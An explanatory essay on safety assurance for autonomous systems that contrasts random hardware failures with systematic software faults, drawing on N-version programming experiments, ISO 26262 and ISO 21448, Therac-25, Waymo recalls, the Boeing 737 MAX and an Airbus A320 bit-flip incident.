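# Software and hardware assurance in autonomous systems: why the work shifts to software and how updated autonomy is assessed

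## How hardware and software fail, and how each has been assured

Assurance is the activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Makers of lifts, boilers and aircraft have long assured safety largely by testing parts, calculating how often they break and fitting spares. These methods work less well for autonomous systems, which are vehicles, aircraft, drones and robots that decide for themselves what to do next, often with nobody at the controls to catch a mistake. These systems make their decisions in software, which fails differently from a motor or a battery.

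The example here is a delivery drone with motors, a battery, a satellite-navigation receiver, a camera and a small flight computer. Its firmware, the software stored in the device, keeps it level, plans the route and picks out wires and people in the camera image. The maker can replace that software with a firmware update, called an over-the-air update when it arrives by radio. Each fixed release is a version, which includes the weights (the numbers set by training) of any neural network in it. If the drone flies version 12 on Monday and version 13 on Tuesday, its motors and airframe are the same, but it may respond differently to a washing line.

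Suppose the drone is required to stay at least three metres from any person. Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, so an engineer would fly the drone towards dummies and measure the gap. Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones, including whether three metres is enough when a child runs at the drone and whether there should be a requirement about dogs. The maker then gathers the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as daytime deliveries over one suburb. Smaller claims, such as "a single motor failure will not make the drone fall on someone", support that overall claim, and a test or a calculation supports each of them.

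### Breakdowns and mistakes

A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown or disturbance that occurs at an unpredictable time but at a rate that engineers can estimate. For example, a drone's motor controller may burn out even though its design was sound, the drone flew well the day before, and the rest of the fleet still works. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) reproduces a similar definition from ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, in which the failure occurs unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and follows a probability distribution.

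The failure rate of many components follows a bathtub-shaped curve as they age. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) models each part of the curve with a Weibull distribution, whose failure rate at age t is (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1), where η sets the time scale and k the shape. When k is below 1, the rate falls with age because parts that were weak from the factory fail early. When k is above 1, the rate rises because parts wear out. When k equals 1, the rate is a constant, λ. In this flat part of the curve, the probability that a part survives for a time t is e^(−λt), which engineers call the exponential model.

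Suppose the drone's motor controller fails at λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours on average. The chance that it fails during a half-hour flight is 1 − e^(−0.000005), or about one in 200,000. With one controller per drone, a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day should therefore expect one such failure about every 200 days, though nobody can predict which drone it will be. The model also implies that a controller with 2,000 hours of use is as likely to survive the next flight as a new one. That holds only on the flat part of the failure-rate curve, so operators retire parts before the rate starts to rise.

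Now suppose version 13 contains a mistake in the height calculation that makes the drone misjudge its altitude whenever the landing site is lower than the take-off site. No part has worn out, but every drone running version 13 makes the same error at every such site and nowhere else. This is a systematic failure, meaning one caused by a mistake in specification, design or code, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A new flight computer with the same firmware would not help. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) quotes the ISO 26262 definition, under which the cause of such a failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something comparable, such as documentation.

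The same sensor can have both random and systematic failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a photodetector's loss of sensitivity as a random hardware failure and a crash of the sensor's firmware as a systematic one. Some faults, such as a calibration that drifts with age, can fit more than one category. Hardware can also fail systematically, because circuit designers make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reject the advice to "build it in hardware instead" for this reason. If the job is complicated, a purely electronic version will be complicated as well, and complexity brings design mistakes. They concede that the discipline of building in hardware might restrain designers from adding functions.

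### What a second copy buys

The classic defence against breakdown is a spare. Suppose the drone has a parachute and a small controller that must fire it when the motors stop. Because the controller sits idle until then, engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. If breakdowns give the controller a pfd of 10⁻⁴, it fails one time in 10,000. Engineers can add a cheap second controller that can also fire the parachute. If the two break down independently, the chance that both fail when needed is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower than with one controller.

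Now let both controllers run the same program, and let that program contain a design fault that some unusual tumble of the drone triggers once in 100,000 demands. Call that probability q = 10⁻⁵. When the tumble comes, both controllers fail together. The pfd of the pair is

q + (1 − q) × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00001001.

The design fault causes about a thousand times as many failures as both controllers breaking down together. Over a million demands, a calculation that assumes independence predicts 0.01 failures, but the pair will produce about ten. A single controller would have produced about 110, so the spare was still worthwhile. A third copy would add almost nothing, because it would reduce only the failures from simultaneous breakdowns, which are already negligible. Nearly all further improvement has to come from finding the design fault.

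### Knight and Leveson's experiment

A differently written program might protect against faults that a copy would share. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, all N run at once, and a voter passes on the majority answer. Aircraft used variants of this idea early. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. If the programs fail independently, their failure probabilities can again be multiplied, so two programs that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ would fail together with probability 10⁻⁸.

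Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile problem. The program had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every student so that the screening would not remove mistakes that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted reference program.

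Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases.

Even if the programs failed independently, some would fail on the same case by chance. If program i fails a random case with probability pᵢ, then under independence the chance that none fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of the terms pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ), and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, gives the expected number of cases where two or more fail as 127 in the million. The observed number was ten times that. The excess was 100.51 times the standard deviation expected under independence, and 2.33 times would have been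 enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Different programmers seem to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults spanned the two universities.

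Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for years. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and they conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that its test cases may have been deliberately hard. They added that a later UCLA study, which the critics cited as contrary evidence, had counted identical faults but never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and the voter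 can't then be relied on to reject the wrong output.

Better evidence came from outside the dispute, from a NASA-led team that included Kelly. The team collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. According to the abstract of the study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, redundancy improves hardware reliability because failures from physical wear-out are independent, but the same conclusion does not follow for design faults.

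The critics were right that one experiment with student programs of 327 to 1,004 lines cannot show what would happen in industry, and Knight and Leveson had said as much. Voting still improved reliability. According to the figures in their reply, a trio of programs failed about four times in 100,000 cases, some 17 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the trio would have failed roughly once in a million cases. Voting therefore helps, but less than multiplying the individual failure probabilities would predict. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities that life-critical software needs.

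AI coding tools have made extra versions easy to produce, but the versions still do not fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents and got 48 usable programs. These failed together on 429 cases in a million, where independence predicts 115. Many had computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of the gain came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. At the 95th percentile, single programs had 429 failures and trios had 419. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 other programming problems. Voting among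 five programs delivered 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model.

### Numbers for parts, procedures for programs

Safety standards have long treated random hardware failures and systematic failures separately. A comparison of standards for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and ISO 26262 is its adaptation to road vehicles. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, explains that both standards set numerical limits on random hardware failures, while developers control systematic failures by following a rigorous process and leave them out of the hardware calculation.

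ISO 26262 sets stricter limits on hardware failure for more dangerous hazards. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. They use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the hardware target for ASIL D as 10 FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. This would allow about three dangerous failures a year across a million cars that are each driven 300 hours a year. The target for ASIL B and C is 100 FIT.

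Designers divide this allowance among the parts involved in the same safety goal. If the control computer uses 3 FIT, the other parts have 7 left. To check the total, engineers can draw a fault tree, one of the methods that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) lists for this purpose. The tree starts from the unwanted event and works down through the combinations of part failures that could cause it. The probabilities of two failures roughly add if either is enough to cause the event, and multiply if both must happen and they are independent.

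For software, ISO 26262 specifies development methods and evidence rather than a permitted number of failures per hour. Part 6 lists the methods and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes. For error handling, for example, graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced functions) is highly recommended at ASIL C, and ASIL D adds independent parallel redundancy. Developers must also produce evidence about the software itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists written software safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration tests and control over changes.

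In aviation, the standards for both software and electronic hardware address the development process, because a complex chip can contain design mistakes just as a program can. DO-178C covers airborne software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has recognised it since 2013 as one acceptable way to show compliance. Its companion, DO-254, covers airborne electronic hardware. Both require more rigour as the consequences of failure get worse. The numerical target, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, applies at the level of the aircraft, and Littlewood and Strigini note that it excludes software faults.

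| Standard | Covers | Treatment of random breakdowns | Treatment of design mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety-related electronics in general | Numerical targets by integrity level | Prescribed development process |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | 10 FIT at ASIL D, 100 FIT at ASIL B and C | Methods and evidence graded by ASIL |
| DO-254 | Airborne electronic hardware | Left to the aircraft-level safety assessment | Design process graded by severity |
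| DO-178C | Airborne software | Does not arise | Development process graded by severity |

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) reports that software is not given a failure rate because it fails systematically and not at random. This explanation is incomplete, because a systematic fault can still cause failures at some rate. Every copy of version 13 contains the height error, but nobody knows when the next drone will be sent to a low landing site and fail. The fleet's failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its surroundings, with many failures in hilly towns and none in flat ones. Engineers can learn how motors break by observing a thousand identical ones, but a thousand copies of version 13 contain only one design.

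Specialists disagree about whether to assign software a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini hold that exempting software is unreasonable if everything else in a safety analysis carries a number, but they also explain why the number is hard to get. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running, and showing that such faults are rare enough, or absent, takes more testing than anyone can do. Khlaaf thinks that applying hardware-style failure rates to software is infeasible and distracts engineers from the design problems that cause the failures. The two positions are close in practice. No one can yet demonstrate in advance that software meets the failure rates required for safety, so the standards rely on the quality of the development process. A good process is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not measure how many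 remain.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is an early example of what can happen when software takes over a job that hardware used to do. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays, and between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from switching on in an unsafe configuration. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for protection.

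In March 1983 the company drew up a fault tree for the machine. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and noted that software does not degrade through wear or fatigue. This is true, and it is why a method designed for parts that wear out could not assess the danger. The company assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

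On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the code checked for edits only during the first part of that time. A correction made later in those eight seconds moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam set for X-rays. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and the patient died five months later. A second patient at the clinic died after an operator entered the same sequence of keystrokes in April.

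A physicist at the University of Chicago then found the same bug in the older Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students edited the settings in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses because its protective circuits kept the beam from starting. The bug was therefore only a nuisance in the Therac-20, although it was lethal in the newer Therac-25.

AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against both hardware failures and software errors. They also caution against attributing the accidents to a single bug. Most computer-related accidents, they write, come from errors in the requirements rather than in the code, so a program can pass verification and still hurt people. Leveson (2017) looked back after thirty years in *The Therac-25* and found that designers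 of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups that remained.

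## The argument that assurance of autonomy must centre on software

Many people think assurance of autonomous machines should centre on software because it takes over the operator's judgement, as well as protective functions like the few it was given in the Therac-25. The argument has four premises. First, decision software is what makes a machine autonomous. Second, the machine's characteristic hazards are wrong decisions made while every part is working. Third, spare parts and failure-rate data control breakdowns but do little about wrong decisions. Fourth, software changes far faster than hardware, so evidence about it goes out of date sooner. All four are broadly right, but each needs a qualification, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of looking at software in isolation.

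### The same drone under two kinds of control

Suppose a pilot flies the delivery drone by radio on Monday, watching its camera image for wires and people. Overnight the maker installs software that detects wires and people and chooses the route. The motors, camera and airframe are unchanged, but on Tuesday the software makes the decisions the pilot made on Monday.

Arms control is a good test of this premise, because inspectors would like to find a physical sign of autonomy. Campaigners want a treaty that bans weapons able to select and attack targets without a human decision but allows remotely controlled ones. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the same physical system could be either kind of weapon, and only the control software would differ. Inspecting a drone's airframe therefore cannot show whether it can select targets unaided. Inspecting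 its program might show this, but armed forces would find that too intrusive, and the owner could upload a modified version soon after the inspectors left.

Another article in Lawfare contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where a violation can leave obvious traces such as cascades of uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Lethal autonomy might be just a setting on a remotely operated weapon. Exports raise the same problem. FlightGlobal reported that a country could legally import combat drones that are not fully autonomous and make them fully autonomous with a software change.

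In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accepted that inspectors could almost never rule out an autonomous option in the software. They proposed instead that states prove human control after each attack. A tamper-proof recorder would store what the operator saw and commanded. The state would keep the record and give an international body only its hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the record. If an attack later came under suspicion, the state would hand over the record, and the body would recompute the hash and compare it with the one on file. The state could keep its military secrets in the meantime but could not alter the evidence undetected. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a summary of the scheme, Gubrud and Altmann add routine on-site inspections and national intelligence, and argue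 that the combination would make cheating too risky for what it might gain.

The scheme has gaps. A record can show that a person pressed a button, but not that the person had time to think about the target. Records also cover only past attacks, so a state could comply for years while keeping an autonomous version ready for a war in which it no longer cared about the treaty.

Inspecting software may be more feasible than this suggests. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that third parties carry out limited software inspections to check whether any AI in a system could control the functions that a treaty regulates. Inspectors would not need to see everything, which partly addresses the worry about secrecy. But the result would hold only for the version they inspected, and they would still need proof that the weapon in the field runs that version.

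A software upload can make a machine autonomous only if the machine already has the necessary sensors and computing power. Many machines do have capable enough hardware. A remotely piloted drone, for example, needs a good camera for its pilot. The maker of the delivery drone can therefore learn little from hardware approval about what the drone will do under version 13 of its software. Any claim about the drone's behaviour has to specify the software version.

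### Wrong decisions with nothing broken

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if nobody wrote down what a car should do at a flooded underpass. It may also be in performance, for example if a camera and its software work as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The flood and the low sun are triggering conditions, which turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting a driver-assistance system to do more than it can.

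ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. The newer ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies, not faults. One way to tell them apart is to imagine restoring everything to the condition its designers intended. If the drone hits a washing line because its camera cable has come loose, reconnecting the cable removes the hazard, so the cause was a fault. If the camera is fine but the neural network was trained on hardly any images of washing lines, there is nothing to restore and the hazard remains, so the cause was an insufficiency. The boundary is less clear for specifications, because a mistake in one causes systematic failures under ISO 26262 and can also be an insufficiency under ISO 21448.

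Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to report safety recalls to NHTSA, so there is a public record of such decisions. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix struck a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have mispredicted how a vehicle in that position would move. A systematic failure would explain both collisions, because two cars running the same software would be expected to make the same mistake in the same rare situation. Two unrelated breakdowns within minutes, involving the same pickup, would be very unlikely.

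In other cases the car detected the obstacle but misjudged it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers a car that hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. The defect arose when the perception software gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which Waymo attributed to how the software detected or responded to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected water that might be impassable on a 40 mph road in April 2026 and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo tightened its operating limits, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

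Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven that drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began to resume public freeway rides on 29 July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

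The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the recall notice that Waymo released another software update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened after that update. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

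The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall as the company's sixth, so the two November recalls bring the total to eight.

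| Filing | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 24E-013 | Mispredicted the motion of a vehicle towed at an angle | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024, 24E-049 | Could hit poles within the road boundary | 672 | Software and map updates |
| May 2025, 25E-034 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update |
| December 2025, 25E084 | Moved off before a school bus had withdrawn its stop signals | 3,067 | Software update |
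| May 2026, 26E026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim: tighter operating limits |
| June 2026, 26E035 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove at speed | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026, 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | Interim: no freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software update |

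NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) carries the number 26E026, and its letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) carries 26E035. Some news pages mistakenly give the flood filing's number for the freeway recall.

None of these recalls has involved replacing a part. In the six filings up to June 2026, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as expected when every vehicle has the same design. The number of vehicles recalled rose mainly because the fleet grew, so it does not show whether the defects became more serious.

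However, the table does not show that hardware rarely fails. Recalls are for defects that many vehicles share, so they over-represent design mistakes of every kind. A single worn-out sensor is no reason for a recall, and Waymo can replace it in its own depot because it owns its cars. The six filings also leave the cause of the defect blank or mark it "not reported", so an outsider often cannot tell whether a programmer made a coding mistake, which would be a fault under ISO 26262, or whether the software worked as designed and the design was inadequate.

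Among ordinary cars, software's share of recalls depends heavily on whether one counts recalls or vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and fixed them with a software update. A count of recalls gives this the same weight as a recall of forty trucks with a loose bolt, but in a count of vehicles it makes up about 7% of the typical US annual total of roughly 30 million. A software remedy also does not prove that the software was at fault. When batteries in the Chevrolet Bolt caught fire, General Motors first sent out software that limited charging, although the defect was in the battery cells. A rising share of software remedies is therefore weak evidence that software causes more of the danger, and better evidence that software has become the cheapest thing to change.

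### What spares and failure rates cannot reach

The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that even separately written programs share mistakes. The problem is worse with identical copies, as the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket showed on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, which track its position and motion, and one served as a backup for the other. Their software came from the Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a value that depended on this speed became too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. Both units shut down, the backup a fraction of a second before the other, and the rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The official inquiry found that the decision to shut a unit down after such an error came from the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, for which switching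 to an identical backup makes sense.

A simple model shows what can reduce wrong decisions. Let eₛ be the number of times per million miles that a car meets situation s, and let pₛ be the chance that its software decides dangerously there. The expected number of dangerous decisions per million miles is then

H = Σ eₛpₛ,

where the sum runs over all situations.

Suppose a car meets a flooded fast road ten times in a million miles (e = 10) and drives into the water half the time (p = 0.5). It then makes 10 × 0.5 = 5 dangerous decisions about floods per million miles. A second computer with the same software changes neither e nor p. Operating limits that keep the car away from 95% of the floods cut e to 0.5 and the total to 0.25, although the software handles floods no better. A new version that drives into the water 1% of the time cuts the total to 0.1 without any limits. Waymo's interim remedies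 for floods and closed lanes reduce e, and its software updates are mostly attempts to reduce p.

These quantities are much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a motor controller. The value of e differs between Phoenix and Miami and from one season to the next, and p can change with every version. The sum also includes situations that nobody has thought of. Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then shrink the hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Bench tests cannot provide a rate for the scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown.

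Redundancy can still help with perception if the sensors work on different principles. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a pedestrian whom a camera has lost in the glare. More sensors would not have helped the car at the flooded road, which had already detected the water. A separate system that overrides bad decisions can also help, but its designers have to measure how often both systems go wrong together.

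Large fleets can also produce a rough kind of failure rate. Rivers cites Waymo's own figure that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is relevant evidence about the fleet as a whole, and it is compatible with all eight recalls, since a car can be much safer than a person on average and still drive into a coned-off lane. But the figure applies only to the software versions and roads on which it was measured. The premise holds if it is stated more carefully: identical spares do not protect against wrong decisions, and a failure rate measured in one place on one version can be applied to other places or versions only if someone can justify doing so.

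### How fast the software changes

On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car hit the pole in the Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA, the company began installing new software on 29 May and had updated all the affected cars by 3 June, 13 days after the collision. By contrast, a recall that replaces a part requires a supply of parts and a workshop visit for every car. The hardware hardly changed over the course of these recalls. Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, with production dates from March 2022, appears in the first of them and was still in the fleet for those of November 2026.

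Frequent software changes can also introduce new errors. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus behaviour, while the sensors "remained fully functional".

Because software changes faster than hardware, the evidence for it goes out of date more often, though this does not show that software is more dangerous. If the drone's maker spends six months testing version 12 and then installs version 13, the tests of the motors still count, but someone has to work out which of the flight tests do. The speed of change is a matter of choice, since aviation authorities approve software slowly and makers revise hardware too, as Waymo has done with its sixth generation. Fast updates can also improve safety by removing a known defect from the whole fleet within days.

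### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a software function that could move a powerful control surface without a command from the pilots, although the aircraft was not autonomous. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which swivelled the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

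On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS again forced the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

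Both accidents began with a bad sensor reading, which gives some reason to call this a hardware failure. But engineers expect sensors to fail, and the aircraft already carried the usual defence, a second vane. Two vanes that fail independently will very rarely both be wrong on the same flight, so comparing their readings would have been enough protection. The comparison would not show which vane was right, but the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS in normal conditions, so the software could have switched MCAS off whenever the vanes disagreed.

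Calling it a software failure is more accurate, but the code did what Boeing had specified, so it would have passed verification. The mistake was in the requirements, which allowed a single sensor to trigger a strong and repeated command. Validation is meant to find such mistakes.

Those requirements rested on assumptions about people. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had simulated the unwanted stabiliser movement without the other warnings that a failed vane sets off at the same time. During development, Boeing had also raised the limit on a single MCAS command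 from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know the function existed.

The repair also combined changes to software, hardware and training. The Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. The new software compares the readings from both vanes, does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and limits MCAS commands to what the pilots can overcome by pulling on the control column. Airlines also had to test the vanes, reroute some wiring and retrain their pilots.

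Leveson, whose study of the Therac-25 reached similar conclusions, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact, including its operators and managing organisations. An engineer can tell whether a valve is reliable by examining it, but not whether the chemical plant around it is safe. Because a system can have an accident even though every component meets its specification, and can stay safe when a component breaks, Leveson considers asking which component failed the wrong way to begin.

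Leveson's method treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the commands that each controller, human or software, can give and ask when each would be dangerous. A command can be missing when it is needed, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. Analysts then look for what could lead the controller to act that way. A common cause is an incorrect model of the system's state. MCAS gave a nose-down command when it should not have because the only vane it used wrongly indicated that the nose was high. The Waymo car at the flooded road did not give the command to stop, although it had detected the water.

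The main weakness of this approach is that it lists dangerous scenarios and their causes but gives no probabilities. It also has no natural boundary, because the regulator and the company's deadlines are part of the system too. Being told to examine everything is little help to whoever must decide whether version 13 may fly.

Even so, I think Leveson's view corrects the four-premise argument more than it refutes it.

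The same Ariane code worked on one rocket and caused the loss of another, so a program's safety depends on the system it runs in and how that system is used. Most of what changes in an autonomous machine is software, and each new version is a reason to reassess the machine. That assessment should cover the software as installed, for example on a particular drone with a particular camera, flying over streets where people may behave in ways its designers did not expect.

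## What still depends on hardware

Focusing assurance on software means assuming that the computer runs the program as written. An incident on an Airbus A320 in October 2025 showed that this assumption can be wrong in flight, and that a software update can make a previously harmless hardware disturbance dangerous.

### The Airbus A320 and software L104

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds, according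 to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA.

The A320's pilots and autopilot send their commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two of these computers are elevator aileron computers (ELACs), and the elevators raise or lower the nose. JetBlue blamed the second ELAC and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. This ruled out everything except a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back, according to *Single Event Upset* by STCE, a Belgian space-weather centre. The flip is a random hardware failure, but it leaves no damage for a mechanic to find.

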